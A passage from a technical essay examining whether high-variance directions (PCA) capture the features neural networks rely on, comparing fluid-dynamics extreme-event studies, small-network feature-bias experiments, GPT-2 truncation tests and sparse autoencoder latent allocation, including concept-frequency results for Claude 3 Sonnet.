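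Zolman and colleagues found the same pattern in the Kolmogorov flow, a two-dimensional turbulent flow driven by a force that varies as a sine wave. They computed the modes from 4,000 snapshots of 65,536 values each. The first two Φ modes looked identical to the first two POD modes, but the Ψ modes were very different. In the first two Ψ coordinates, ordinary states formed a ring with the bursts of dissipation inside it, whereas in the first two POD coordinates the bursts were scattered among the ordinary states.

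Distance from the centre of the ring corresponds to the strength of one large-scale wave. *A variational approach to probing extreme events in turbulent dynamical systems* (2017) had already identified how bursts begin by searching for the states that lead to extremes. Energy passes from the large-scale wave to the average flow, which then draws more energy from the driving force. The warning sign is the weakening of a large structure, so this flow is a poor example of a trigger hidden at low energy. It better illustrates how POD can produce unhelpful coordinates.

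Zolman and colleagues compared CoBRAS and POD by training a standard classifier to predict whether a burst would occur within a given time. With two CoBRAS modes, the share of bursts it caught stayed high for windows of up to about 8 time units and levelled off at 50% beyond 16. POD needed at least eight modes to do as well. This is a clear advantage for CoBRAS, but eight modes out of thousands is still few, so the relevant information was fairly high in POD's ranking. The advantage also narrowed in more turbulent versions of the flow.

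A classifier given only the two CoBRAS modes even caught more bursts than one given the whole state. So keeping every POD mode, which preserves the whole state, would not have guaranteed better predictions from this amount of data.

Chaos also limits how early any method can predict a burst. In *Hierarchy of extreme-event predictability in turbulence revealed by machine learning* (2026), most extreme events in the Kolmogorov flow could be predicted no more than about 7 time units ahead, or one to two Lyapunov times. A Lyapunov time is how long a tiny error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Some events could be predicted more than four Lyapunov times ahead.

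A network of 101 coupled oscillators, used as a model of firing neurons, is a better example of how ranking by variance can miss an influential variable. Each oscillator has two variables, one about ten times smaller than the other, and the leading POD modes largely ignore the smaller one. The CoBRAS modes peak sharply at oscillator 23 in both variables and show that the relative sign of the two affects whether the whole network fires together. Ansmann and colleagues had previously found that extreme events become much more likely once 23 oscillators are active. Rescaling the variables to equal variance would have reduced POD's disadvantage, but it wouldn't have identified oscillator 23.

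The table gives the accuracy of classifiers that used CoBRAS modes. The classifiers predicted events up to 50 time units ahead for the oscillators and up to 200 for rogue waves.

| System | Events predicted | Uneventful cases correctly identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 101 oscillators | 87% | 96% |
| 1,001 oscillators | 92.6% | 96.4% |
| 10,000 oscillators, partly random connections | 95.7% | 84.3% |
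| Rogue waves | 92.7% | 97.7% |

These rates are less impressive when events are rare. If only 1% of cases led to a rogue wave, the classifier in the last row would raise a false alarm in 2.3% of the other cases, and about 70% of its alarms would be false.

Zolman and colleagues also used the modes to prevent events, which tests influence more directly than prediction does. In the Kolmogorov flow, they repeatedly pushed the state back towards the ring, and no bursts occurred in a run that had several without control. For rogue waves, they acted on at most 3% of the domain at a time and prevented extreme heights. These experiments show that pushing along the chosen directions can stop events. They don't show that POD modes would have failed, because Zolman and colleagues compared the controlled runs only with uncontrolled ones.

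### The knowledge each remedy requires

To condition on an event, an analyst needs a way to recognise it, recorded or simulated examples, and a time window long enough to include its trigger. Schmidt and Schmid could define a burst by the pressure at a single point. They needed equations only to check the modes afterwards, not to compute them. But conditioning cannot help with an event that nobody has recorded or thought to define.

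Computing influence-weighted modes doesn't require labelled events, but the analyst has to decide which outcome matters and over what period. In the Kolmogorov flow, a wave with four periods across the domain ranked first when Zolman and colleagues followed dissipation for 1 time unit. When they followed it for 8, the wave did not clearly appear in the first six modes. Predictions from four modes barely changed, so the choice of time period affected the explanation more than the forecast.

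The method also needs gradients, which most simulators don't provide. Zolman and colleagues trained a neural network on snapshots of the Kolmogorov flow to predict the state one time unit later, and used the network's gradients instead. The first two modes were nearly identical to those from the real simulator.

Even exact gradients describe only the effect of very small changes around the sampled states. If a trigger had no effect until it passed a threshold, gradients taken below the threshold would be zero. So even a gradient-based method that doesn't use labelled events must sample the conditions in which the trigger matters.

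### How far the comparison with networks goes

A neural network is in some ways easier to study than a flow. Its weights specify the computation exactly, and backpropagation gives exact gradients without a substitute model, so both remedies have counterparts in networks. But the fluid results depend on physics that networks lack.

Kinetic energy in a fluid is a physical quantity that the equations of motion constrain, although analysts have some choice over what to count. Schmidt and Schmid used squared pressure and excluded the jet's core, while Leask and McDonell applied POD to the brightness of pixels in videos. Activation variance, by contrast, can change without any change in what the network does. In an attention head, for example, one matrix produces value vectors and another maps them to the head's output. Multiplying the first by any invertible matrix and adjusting the second to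 undo it leaves the output the same, but can completely reorder the variances of the value vectors.

Fluid dynamicists can also check a mode against an independent theory. Schmidt and Schmid compared their mode with the disturbance predicted by the linearised equations. Zolman and colleagues recovered mechanisms that others had already derived. With a network's weights, a researcher can rerun the computation and intervene on it, but usually has no separate theory to predict which internal direction should cause a particular behaviour.

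Flows and networks also differ in the role of time. An extreme event in a flow develops from the flow's earlier state under the same equations, so it may have a precursor. A trigger phrase in a prompt comes from outside the network, and the tokens before it may contain no sign of it. The closest parallel to transient growth is a small displacement at one layer that later layers amplify.

The fluid studies mostly concern events far more common than one in 100,000, with triggers that are weak when they occur, but the trigger-phrase feature is strong when active and almost never active. The fluid results are therefore more direct evidence about features that a network represents weakly but relies on, whether or not those features are rare.

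## Features a network uses but represents weakly

### Two features that matter equally

Testing whether variance tracks importance in a neural network is easier when we already know how the network uses each feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular entry was 1. The hard question was whether four other entries added up to an odd number. Flipping any one of the four changes the hard answer, so no weighted sum of the entries gives it. The rest of the list was random noise that the networks had to learn to ignore. Each answer was "yes" half the time, independently of the other.

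The networks had four hidden layers, and the main measurements come from the last, which had 64 units. Each output is computed directly from those 64 values, and each feature determines one output, so the two features play the same role in that layer. By the end of training, both outputs were perfectly accurate on new inputs. If variance measured importance, the two features should have accounted for about the same share of the variance.

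Lampinen and colleagues measured each feature's share of the variance by fitting a linear regression that predicted the 64 activation values from one answer. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of the same experiments, puts the share at over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one. Both features were on half the time, so a tenfold difference in variance means the easy feature moved the activation about 3.2 times as far.

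In a plot of the first two principal components, the inputs form two clusters that depend only on the easy feature. Someone who saw only this plot would think the network computed nothing else. Lampinen and colleagues also kept only the leading components of the layer in one network and computed the answers from those. Two components were enough for perfect easy answers, but the hard answers stayed at chance until they kept at least four. (The exact number probably shouldn't be given much weight, because the hard feature separates along the third component in their plots of such networks.) When they removed the leading components instead, the easy answers failed first.

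In networks trained on two easy features, the hard feature was on the fourth of 64 components, so an analyst would lose it only by keeping three or fewer. It moved to the fifth or sixth component in networks trained on three or four easy features. Lampinen and colleagues expect that in a network with hundreds of features, the easier ones would hide some complex but important ones in any ordinary plot, but they didn't test networks with that many features.

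Inspecting single units instead of components would have had the same problem. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one.

These measurements show the directions that represent the features, but not whether the network uses them. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues took one trained network and computed the difference between its average activation when a feature was present and when it was absent. They then added multiples of this difference to the network's activations or subtracted them. Shifting the activations along the easy feature's direction could reverse the easy answer on every test input without changing any hard answer. Shifting them along the hard feature's direction reversed every hard answer, and only extremely large shifts also changed easy answers.

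Altering either feature reverses one of the network's two answers, even though one feature has ten times the variance of the other. A smaller push reversed the hard answers. The hard feature has lower variance, but the output responds more strongly to it, as we would expect if importance is variance times sensitivity.

### Why the hard feature is weaker

Part of the difference comes from the order in which the network learns. Even before training, a linear classifier could read the easy feature from the network's last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. The network soon answers the easy question perfectly, but the easy feature's variance keeps growing long afterwards, especially while the network is learning the hard question. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard question first and added the easy one later, the gap in variance narrowed, but the easy feature still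 had more.

The rest of the difference seems to arise because a network can compute the hard feature in many ways. For a simpler feature, whether exactly one of two entries is 1, a network could check that at least one is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and combine the results. These strategies produce different intermediate quantities, and different units can follow different strategies. The variance involved in computing the feature is then spread over several directions, and a regression on the final answer counts only part of it.

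To count all the variance related to the hard question, Lampinen and colleagues gave each of the 16 possible patterns of the four entries its own label and measured the variance that the labels explained together. When the network learned both questions at once, a large gap between the easy and hard features remained. When it learned the hard question first, the gap vanished, and the hard feature sometimes explained slightly more variance than the easy one. The 5% figure therefore understates how much of the activation relates to the hard question. It is still the relevant figure for someone looking for the answer itself, because the other variance represents intermediate steps.

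### Features present in 10% of the data

All the features so far were present half the time, so they show that a feature can be weak without being rare. Lampinen and colleagues tested the effect of frequency separately by training 32 networks on four features at once. Two were easy and two were hard, and within each pair one feature was present in 50% of the data and the other in 10%. The networks again learned all four perfectly, but at each level of difficulty the rarer feature explained less of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a rarer feature effectively receives fewer training updates, so the network learns it later.

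Some of this drop comes from rarity alone. A feature's variance includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the time the feature is present. This factor is 0.25 for a feature present half the time and 0.09 for one present 10% of the time, so with equal magnitudes the rarer feature would explain only 36% as much variance. Lampinen and colleagues compared shares of variance, not magnitudes, so this experiment doesn't show whether the network also moved its activation less for the rarer feature. It probably did, because changing the order of training changed the variance of equally common features, and differences in p can't explain that.

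If rare features also tend to be weak, they are harder for PCA to recover than their low firing rates alone would make them. PCA needs 100 times as many tokens to recover a feature that is ten times rarer but equally strong, and 1,600 times as many if the feature is also half as strong. However, a feature present in 10% of the data is still far more common than one that fires on one token in 100,000, and massive activations are both rare and strong.

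### Where the bias shrinks or reverses

The bias towards easy features appears in other kinds of networks, with exceptions. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers in which an encoder read a sequence of letters and a decoder reported several features of the sequence, one at a time. Just before the output, features generally explained more variance if they were simpler or if the decoder reported them earlier. In the encoder, more complex features still explained less variance, but features that involved more letters tended to explain more.

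The pattern also changed within a single network. In transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, the simplest feature, the type of the first bracket, explained the most variance just before the output, but nesting depth explained the most in the encoder. In transformers trained on English sentences, features with many possible values explained the most variance near the output. The identity of a noun explained much more than whether it was singular or plural.

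The clearest reversal of the expected order occurred in image classifiers. Lampinen and colleagues trained two types of network to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. In ordinary convolutional networks, colour explained the most variance, as expected, since it is visible in any single pixel. In ResNets, which add each layer's input to its output much as transformers do, shape explained the most, even though the networks learned colour first and shape last. This reversal disappeared when the images contained two other objects that the network had to ignore and each question had only two possible answers. Colour and texture then explained more variance than shape in ResNets too.

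Training details mattered as well. In the small networks with two features, combining Adam, a common optimiser, with moderate dropout (switching off random units during training) gave the hard feature slightly more variance than the easy one, but only once training had fully converged. Before that, the easy feature dominated even when the network had nearly mastered the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues expect large models to resemble this earlier stage, because developers usually stop training them before full convergence. Their transformers trained on letter sequences kept the usual bias with or without dropout.

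These exceptions make it hard to predict which features a given network will represent weakly, but most of them don't support using variance to measure importance. If a ResNet classifies colour and shape equally well but gives shape more variance, the variance is just as misleading as in a network with the opposite bias. Variance was a fair guide to importance only where the gap in variance between features nearly closed, as in the last hidden layer of the image networks trained on several objects.

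The bias can also affect classifiers later trained on a network's activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained such classifiers on labels that the easy and the hard feature predicted equally well, then tested them on data where the two features disagreed. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A probe could similarly learn an easy feature that accompanies the property we want to detect, even if the activations also represent the property itself.

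### Truncating GPT-2

The networks in these experiments were tiny, and Lampinen and colleagues chose the features. A language model has far too many features to check one by one, but we can truncate its activations and see how much worse its predictions become. *Variance Is Not Importance* reports a test on GPT-2 small that replaced the residual stream at blocks 3 to 8, out of 12, with a reconstruction from the leading principal components. The test measured perplexity, the exponential of the model's average loss. A perplexity of 47 means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens. The last column of the table gives the loss for each perplexity.

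| Components kept | Variance kept | Perplexity | Loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 768 (unmodified) | 100% | 47 | 3.9 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 5.0 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 6.3 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 8.1 |

Removing the last 512 components, which together hold about 0.1% of the variance, tripled the perplexity. Those components must therefore carry information that the model needs for ordinary text. Rare features hardly affect an average over ordinary text, so most of the increase must come from features that the model uses often but represents with little variance.

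The test used only 16 text samples for evaluation, and it changed several blocks, so errors from one truncation could grow in later ones. It also shows only that the 256 leading components aren't enough. To call variance a bad ranking, we would need to know that a different set of 256 directions would do better.

A second test in the paper comes closer to that question, though on a different model, Mistral 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions. It used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in one layer that correlate most strongly with directions in another. The 128 directions in a middle block that best predicted the final block's output overlapped by only 4% with the 128 leading principal components. Two random sets of 128 directions would overlap by about 3%, if overlap means the share of one set's squared length that lies within the other. So in this test, high variance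 was almost no help in identifying the directions that best predicted the output.

The 4% figure is suggestive at best. The analysis fitted its directions to about 8,000 tokens, or two for each dimension, and with so little data it can find strong correlations that are partly accidental. Correlation with the final block also doesn't show that the model uses a direction. The perplexities are stronger evidence because they come from changing the model.

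### Massive activations

Two of the 768 principal components account for 90% of the variance after block 3 of GPT-2, as in its final layer. *Variance Is Not Importance* doesn't explain why, but a likely cause is massive activations, which are very large values that often occur on the first token of the input. A few such tokens can dominate the variance of a whole dataset.

Suppose a massive activation occurs on the first token of every 256-token sample, so its firing rate p is 1/256. To account for 90% of the variance, it has to contribute nine times as much variance as everything else combined. That means p(1 − p)m² = 9V, where m is the size of the massive activation and V is the variance of everything else. This gives m ≈ 48√V, so the activation on the first token has to be about 48 times as long as a typical activation on the other 255, measured from the average. The same direction could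 be nearly constant on those 255 tokens and still rank first by variance.

High variance of this kind reflects how extreme a few tokens are and is a poor measure of how much information the direction carries on the other tokens. It also makes percentages of explained variance hard to interpret. An analyst who kept enough components to explain 90% of the variance would keep two and discard 766. Massive activations can similarly inflate the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders.

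It would be convenient if massive activations explained the truncation results completely, because then we could exclude a few tokens and go back to trusting the ranking. But the numbers suggest otherwise. If the first two components hold 90% of the variance, the other 766 share 10%. Keeping 256 components loses only 0.1% of the total, or about 1% of that remainder, and the perplexity still triples. The ranking among the ordinary components therefore leaves out useful information as well. (This estimate assumes that the figure of 90% after block 3 also roughly holds for the later blocks.)

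### Where common word concepts lie

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, studied particular concepts instead of overall performance and found that language models tend to encode them in low-variance directions. This finding needs careful interpretation, because "low-variance" here doesn't refer to the variance of the activations.

A language model's unembedding matrix turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It has one row per token, and each row is a vector with as many entries as the activation. Acharya and colleagues computed the covariance of these rows and ranked its eigenvectors by eigenvalue, as in PCA but without centring the rows first. They report that centring made little difference. They then took 27 concepts that involve pairs of words, such as different forms of a verb, and defined each concept's direction as the average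 difference between the final-layer activations for the two words in each pair.

To find where each concept direction falls in the ranking, they started at the highest-ranked eigenvector and moved down until the eigenvectors covered half of the direction's squared length. On average across 17 models, these eigenvectors held 92.6% of the variance in the unembedding matrix, compared with 75.8% for random directions. Adding 15 more categories of word pairs, such as animals and their young, barely changed their main measure of how far concepts lie towards the low-variance end of the ranking.

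On this main measure, concept directions leaned towards low variance in all 17 models. Random directions do too, because a small number of dimensions hold a large part of the variance, and a random direction spreads its length evenly over all dimensions, so most of it falls in those with low variance. In 13 of the 17 models, concept directions leaned further towards low variance than random directions did. The exceptions were two small Llama 3.2 models, Mistral 7B and OLMoE.

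Subtracting the activations for two similar words could also create the effect, by cancelling high-variance parts that the words share. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with directions from sparse autoencoders and linear probes, which don't involve subtraction. These directions also tended towards low variance, with scores between −0.17 and −0.28 (negative scores mean low variance), which makes it less likely that subtraction caused the result. But random directions in the 17 models scored between −0.16 and −0.28, so these scores alone don't show that concepts differ from random directions.

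A more basic problem with reading this as a result about PCA is that the eigenvalues measure sensitivity, the factor that PCA leaves out. Each row of the unembedding matrix determines how much a token's score changes when the activation moves. A direction's eigenvalue is therefore the average squared change in the token scores for a push of length 1 along it, apart from a small constant that the method adds and the normalisation that models apply before this step. A direction with a low eigenvalue could still have very high variance in the activations. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the covariance of the activations, so their warning that PCA may miss concepts goes beyond what they measured.

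A low eigenvalue doesn't mean a direction is unimportant either. Suppose one direction changes the scores of 50 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 by 10 each and leaves the rest unchanged. Its average squared change is 0.1. Another direction that moves every score up or down by 1 has an average squared change of 1 and ranks much higher, although the first could decide which of its 50 tokens comes next. Averaging over the vocabulary hides this effect, just as averaging over text hides a feature that rarely fires.

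Acharya and colleagues also added parts of the concept directions to the activations while the models processed text. In four of the five models tested, adding the part along the highest-ranked tenth of directions disrupted predictions more than adding the part along the lowest-ranked tenth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the highest-ranked part raised perplexity by 383% and the lowest-ranked part by 223%. We would expect roughly this from a ranking by sensitivity. The comparison covers only settings where neither part ruined the model's predictions, and Acharya and colleagues chose that limit after seeing the results.

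The word pairs concern ordinary vocabulary and grammar. If the result carries over to activation variance, it would be evidence that models represent some common concepts weakly, but it would not be evidence about rare ones. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to abstract concepts such as honesty.

### Evidence that high-variance directions matter

Other experiments on language models found large effects from the highest-variance directions. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Guda describes a test on ten models trained to follow instructions. Guda removed the direction of the token each model was about to predict, then grouped the remaining directions by variance. At about 70% of the model's depth, Guda applied a fixed random rotation within one group at each generated token. The rotation changes the direction of the activation within that group but preserves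 its length.

Scrambling the group with the highest variance changed the first token of the answer in 64% of prompts and the kind of response in 42.3% of outputs. For example, when asked to continue a story about a spacecraft, Llama 8B normally continued it, but with this group scrambled it began by offering to help with the story. Scrambling the next group changed the kind of response in only 8.8% of outputs, and the text first diverged after five or six tokens on average. For a random group of 12 directions, the text diverged after about 23 tokens. In one model, GPT-OSS 120B, scrambling the second group changed the first token more often than scrambling the first group did.

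High-variance directions clearly matter in this test, but its design favours them. Rotating a group of directions moves the activations further when the activations vary more along those directions. The test therefore measures the combined effect of variance and sensitivity, and it can't show whether a push of equal size would have a larger effect along a low-variance direction. Guda also found a set of directions in the low-variance remainder whose rotation made 92.3% of outputs fail, the largest effect of any rotation in the study.

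Guda also reports that the direction of the predicted token lies 84° to 87° from the main axes of variance. This is, if anything, slightly closer than chance would give, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are typically within about a degree of 90°. The angles are therefore weak evidence for Guda's suggestion that ranking by variance misses how models organise their predictions.

Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, studied a ResNet that sorts small images into ten classes with 92.5% accuracy. They trained three simple types of classifier on the leading principal components of the activations after each of the network's eight blocks. In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough to reach 90% of the best accuracy. Those components held only 20% to 40% of the variance,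 so most of the variance wasn't needed for that level of accuracy.

In the earlier blocks, the results depended on the classifier. Two of the three types did best with about 100 components. The third, a linear support vector machine, kept improving as Harley and colleagues added components, up to the full set. The low-variance components in these blocks therefore contained useful information that the other two classifiers couldn't use. Harley and colleagues tested separate classifiers rather than the network's own later layers, so the results don't show whether or how the network uses this information.

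The last blocks are an especially easy case for PCA. Harley and colleagues suggest that by then the activations for all images of a class have nearly collapsed to a single point. Ten points span at most nine dimensions around their average, so nine components could keep everything. The ten classes are also equally common. An eleventh class that appeared once in 100,000 images, at a similar distance from the average, would add only about 1/9,000 as much variance as one of the others. Two or three components could still give excellent overall accuracy while losing that class completely.

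Leading components can even reveal how a network computes its answer. Kitouni and colleagues found that in networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like hours on a clock, the numbers form a circle in the first two components. The network adds two numbers by averaging their positions, and the slice of the plane where the average falls determines the answer. In their networks for nuclear physics, the numbers of protons and neutrons form a helix in the first three components. Stretching the helix shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant amount, like one of the terms in a standard formula for binding energy. In both cases every prediction depends on the same few quantities, so the important features are also common and strong.

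Whether leading components are enough can also depend on the test data. In earlier work cited by Lampinen and colleagues, Friedman and colleagues simplified transformers by keeping only the leading components of the vectors that control attention. The simplified models behaved accurately on data like the training data but failed to generalise properly to harder test sets. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the harder cases may depend on more complex features with less variance, which the truncation removed. Testing the simplified models only on data like the training data would not have revealed this failure.

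## Which rare features a sparse dictionary learns

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of latents pointing in any direction, so a rare feature is much more likely to get its own latent than its own principal component. But the number of latents is limited, and training favours the ones that reduce the loss most.

### What one more latent is worth

An SAE's loss on an activation x is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N),

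where x̂ is the reconstruction, f₁ to f_N are the activations of the N latents, and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Researchers call a penalty on the sum of the activations an L1 penalty. Each latent's direction has length 1 here, so training can't avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

Suppose a feature moves the activation by m on a fraction p of tokens, and nothing else in the activation overlaps with its direction. Without a latent for the feature, each firing adds m² to the squared error. With a latent that points in the right direction and has activation f, each firing costs

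(m − f)² + λf,

which is smallest when f = m − λ/2. The latent therefore underestimates the feature's magnitude by λ/2, a bias known as shrinkage. The remaining loss is λm − λ²/4, so each firing saves m² − λm + λ²/4, or (m − λ/2)². Averaged over all tokens, the latent saves

p(m − λ/2)².

If m is λ/2 or less, the best activation is zero, and a latent would save nothing however often the feature fired.

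PCA ranks a rare feature by pm², the variance it adds. An SAE latent for the feature reduces the loss by p(m − λ/2)² per token, which is almost the same when m is much larger than λ/2 but slightly favours strong features. For example, a feature with p = 0.001 and m = 2 adds 0.004 to the variance, and so does one with p = 0.00001 and m = 20. With λ = 1, a latent for the first reduces the loss by 0.00225 per token, and a latent for the second reduces it by 0.0038. Neither quantity includes the feature's effect on the model's output, so neither objective favours an important feature over an unimportant one with the same p and m.

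Some SAEs enforce sparsity differently. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount λ to the loss for each active latent. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest latent activations on each token, a design called TopK. The same reasoning gives a latent's value under both methods. In the last row, s is the activation of the latent that the new one displaces from the top k.

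| Sparsity method | Average saving per token | When a latent is worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 penalty | p(m − λ/2)² | m > λ/2 |
| L0 penalty | p(m² − λ) | m² > λ |
| TopK | p(m² − s²) | m > s |

In every version, the saving is proportional to p, the feature's firing rate in the SAE's training data. Training on selected text can therefore change p.

### Why noise matters less than in PCA

In the earlier example, PCA missed a rare feature (p = 0.00001, m = 20) because the layer had noise with a variance of 1 in each of its 4,096 dimensions. An SAE trained on the same layer would gain much less than PCA from representing that noise.

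*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used a penalty of λ = 5 on activations scaled so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions. The example layer already has almost exactly that scale. With λ = 5, a latent reduces the loss only on tokens where the activation along its direction exceeds 2.5. Noise exceeds 2.5 on about 0.6% of tokens, and usually not by much, so a latent pointing in a direction with only noise reduces the loss by just 0.0012 per token on average. If the latent points along the rare feature instead, the feature's firings reduce the average loss by another 0.00001 × 17.5² = 0.0031 per token, more than twice the reduction from noise.

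The noise on one token is spread over all 4,096 dimensions, so rebuilding it accurately would require thousands of active latents, which would incur a large penalty. Gao and colleagues found signs of a similar effect in real models. When they fitted curves to the reconstruction error of increasingly large SAEs, the fit improved substantially if they allowed for some error that would remain however many latents were added. They suggest unstructured noise as a possible explanation.

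The comparison changes if the background is much stronger in some directions. With a background variance of 10, a latent would reduce the loss by about 1.2 per token just by reconstructing noise, hundreds of times the reduction from representing the rare feature. PCA would also rank the noisy direction above the rare feature. But two latents can represent one direction, one for positive values and one for negative. Even if all 4,096 directions had a strong background, representing them would take only about 8,200 latents, and a dictionary may contain millions.

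A latent for the rare feature also doesn't have to be perpendicular to the others. If the feature's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with a common feature's direction, the dictionary can contain both unchanged, whereas PCA has to mix them. So a rare feature mainly competes with other sparse features for a latent. A dictionary with N latents should include the feature if its value of p(m − λ/2)² is among the N largest.

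The SAE still needs enough data to learn the rare feature rather than memorise individual tokens. In a million tokens, the feature fires about 10 times, so learning it would reduce the total loss by about 3,060. Memorising a single noise token, whose activation has length about 64, would reduce it by about 3,780 (61.5²). In 8 billion tokens, the feature would fire about 80,000 times, and learning it would reduce the loss thousands of times more than memorising any one token. Templeton and colleagues also use each activation only once in training, which leaves little opportunity to memorise it.

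### Frequent features first

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing N latents among features. They assume that each latent responds to only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the activation space. The average loss is then a sum with one term for each feature:

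p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

Here pᵢ is the firing rate of feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents for it, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss that remains when it fires.

In the simplest case, every feature is a single direction with a magnitude of 1. Ignoring shrinkage, each firing adds 1 to the loss if the feature has no latent and λ if it has one. For a feature that fires with probability p, the first latent therefore lowers the expected loss by p(1 − λ), and a second would not lower it further. The loss is lowest when each of the N most frequent features has one latent, so a larger dictionary keeps every feature that a smaller one had and adds rarer ones in decreasing order of frequency.

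How rare these features are depends on how quickly firing rates fall. Michaud and colleagues assume that the firing rate of the i-th most frequent feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), where α is a positive constant. If α is 0.5, a dictionary 100 times larger reaches features 1,000 times rarer.

Real features differ in magnitude, so the order would follow p(m − λ/2)² instead of p alone. The allocation model also describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not find.

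### When latents tile a common feature

Some features may need more than one dimension. A network could represent the time of year as a point on a circle, for example, with December next to January. Michaud and colleagues call such a feature a manifold. They trained small SAEs on points from a circle of radius 1 to see how many latents a single manifold could take up.

Four latents, pointing in both directions along the two axes, can reconstruct every point. But a point at 45° needs two of them, each with an activation of 0.71, for a total penalty of 1.41λ. A latent pointing straight at that point would reduce the penalty to λ. With evenly spaced latents, the largest penalty for any point is 1.41λ with 4 latents, 1.08λ with 8 and 1.01λ with 24, again ignoring shrinkage. In the experiments, the loss kept falling slightly as the latents divided the circle into smaller arcs, which Michaud and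 colleagues call tiling, and it levelled off only after dozens of latents.

Each extra latent on the circle reduces the loss very little per firing, but a common feature fires on many tokens, so tiling it may reduce the total loss more than learning a new rare feature. To find out when this happens, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss for every feature falls as n^−β, where n is its number of latents. When β is small, the loss falls slowly, and even the thousandth latent still reduces it a little.

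The n-th latent for feature i then saves about pᵢβn^−(1+β). In the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another can't reduce the loss, so this saving has to be equal for all features that have latents. It follows that nᵢ is proportional to i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β). There are two cases:

- If β is larger than α, the numbers fall slowly down the list, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N.
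- If β is smaller than α, a few common features take most of the latents. The number of features found grows only as N raised to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, that power is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger would find only five times as many features. The share of latents that represent new features would keep shrinking as the dictionary grew.

A single manifold can cause this. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most frequent feature a manifold and all the others single directions, with α = 0.5 and a much smaller β. Under the best allocation of 100 million latents, about 97 million tiled the manifold, so the dictionary learned only 3 million features. A β of 0.05 would give almost exactly this split. Without this tiling, the rarest feature learned would have been about 190 times rarer.

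Michaud and colleagues doubt that this happens in practice, mainly because real features seem likely to vary in magnitude. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, where every point has the same magnitude, they measured a β of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When they let the magnitude vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, so an eight-dimensional manifold that varied this way would take only about 16 latents.

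They also looked for signs of tiling in Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. If many latents tiled one manifold, their directions would nearly coincide. In some of these SAEs, 10 to 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the SAE they examined more closely, none of those neighbours activated on 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not tiling a manifold. An SAE trained on an image model did have many nearly identical directions, but these could be duplicates.

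The value of α is less certain than Michaud and colleagues suggest. They sorted the Gemma Scope latents by firing rate and found that the rates fell with an exponent of 0.57 to 0.74, which they read as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their model is 1 + α, so these measurements would imply a negative α and no runaway tiling. The measurements also cover only the latents ranked 100 to 10,000, and the firing rates of latents may differ from those of the underlying features. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

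### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues measured how rare a concept can be and still get a latent. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in March 2024. To check for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt that named it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active latents on the last token. The model then explained what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any of the explanations was specific to the concept.

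Even the largest dictionary lacked latents for some places the model could name. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

Concept frequency explained much of which concepts lacked a latent. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not. In all four categories, concepts had a 50% chance of having a latent at a similar frequency, slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents (those that activate at least once in a large sample).

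| Latents | Live latents | Frequency for an even chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1 million | just under 1 in 1 million |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | just under 1 in 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 12 million | just under 1 in 12 million |

By extrapolation, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to learn a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, but only about 100,000 to learn one as frequent as the invented trigger phrase, at one token in 100,000. These are frequencies of names, though, and a latent for a city may also fire on descriptions that never name it.

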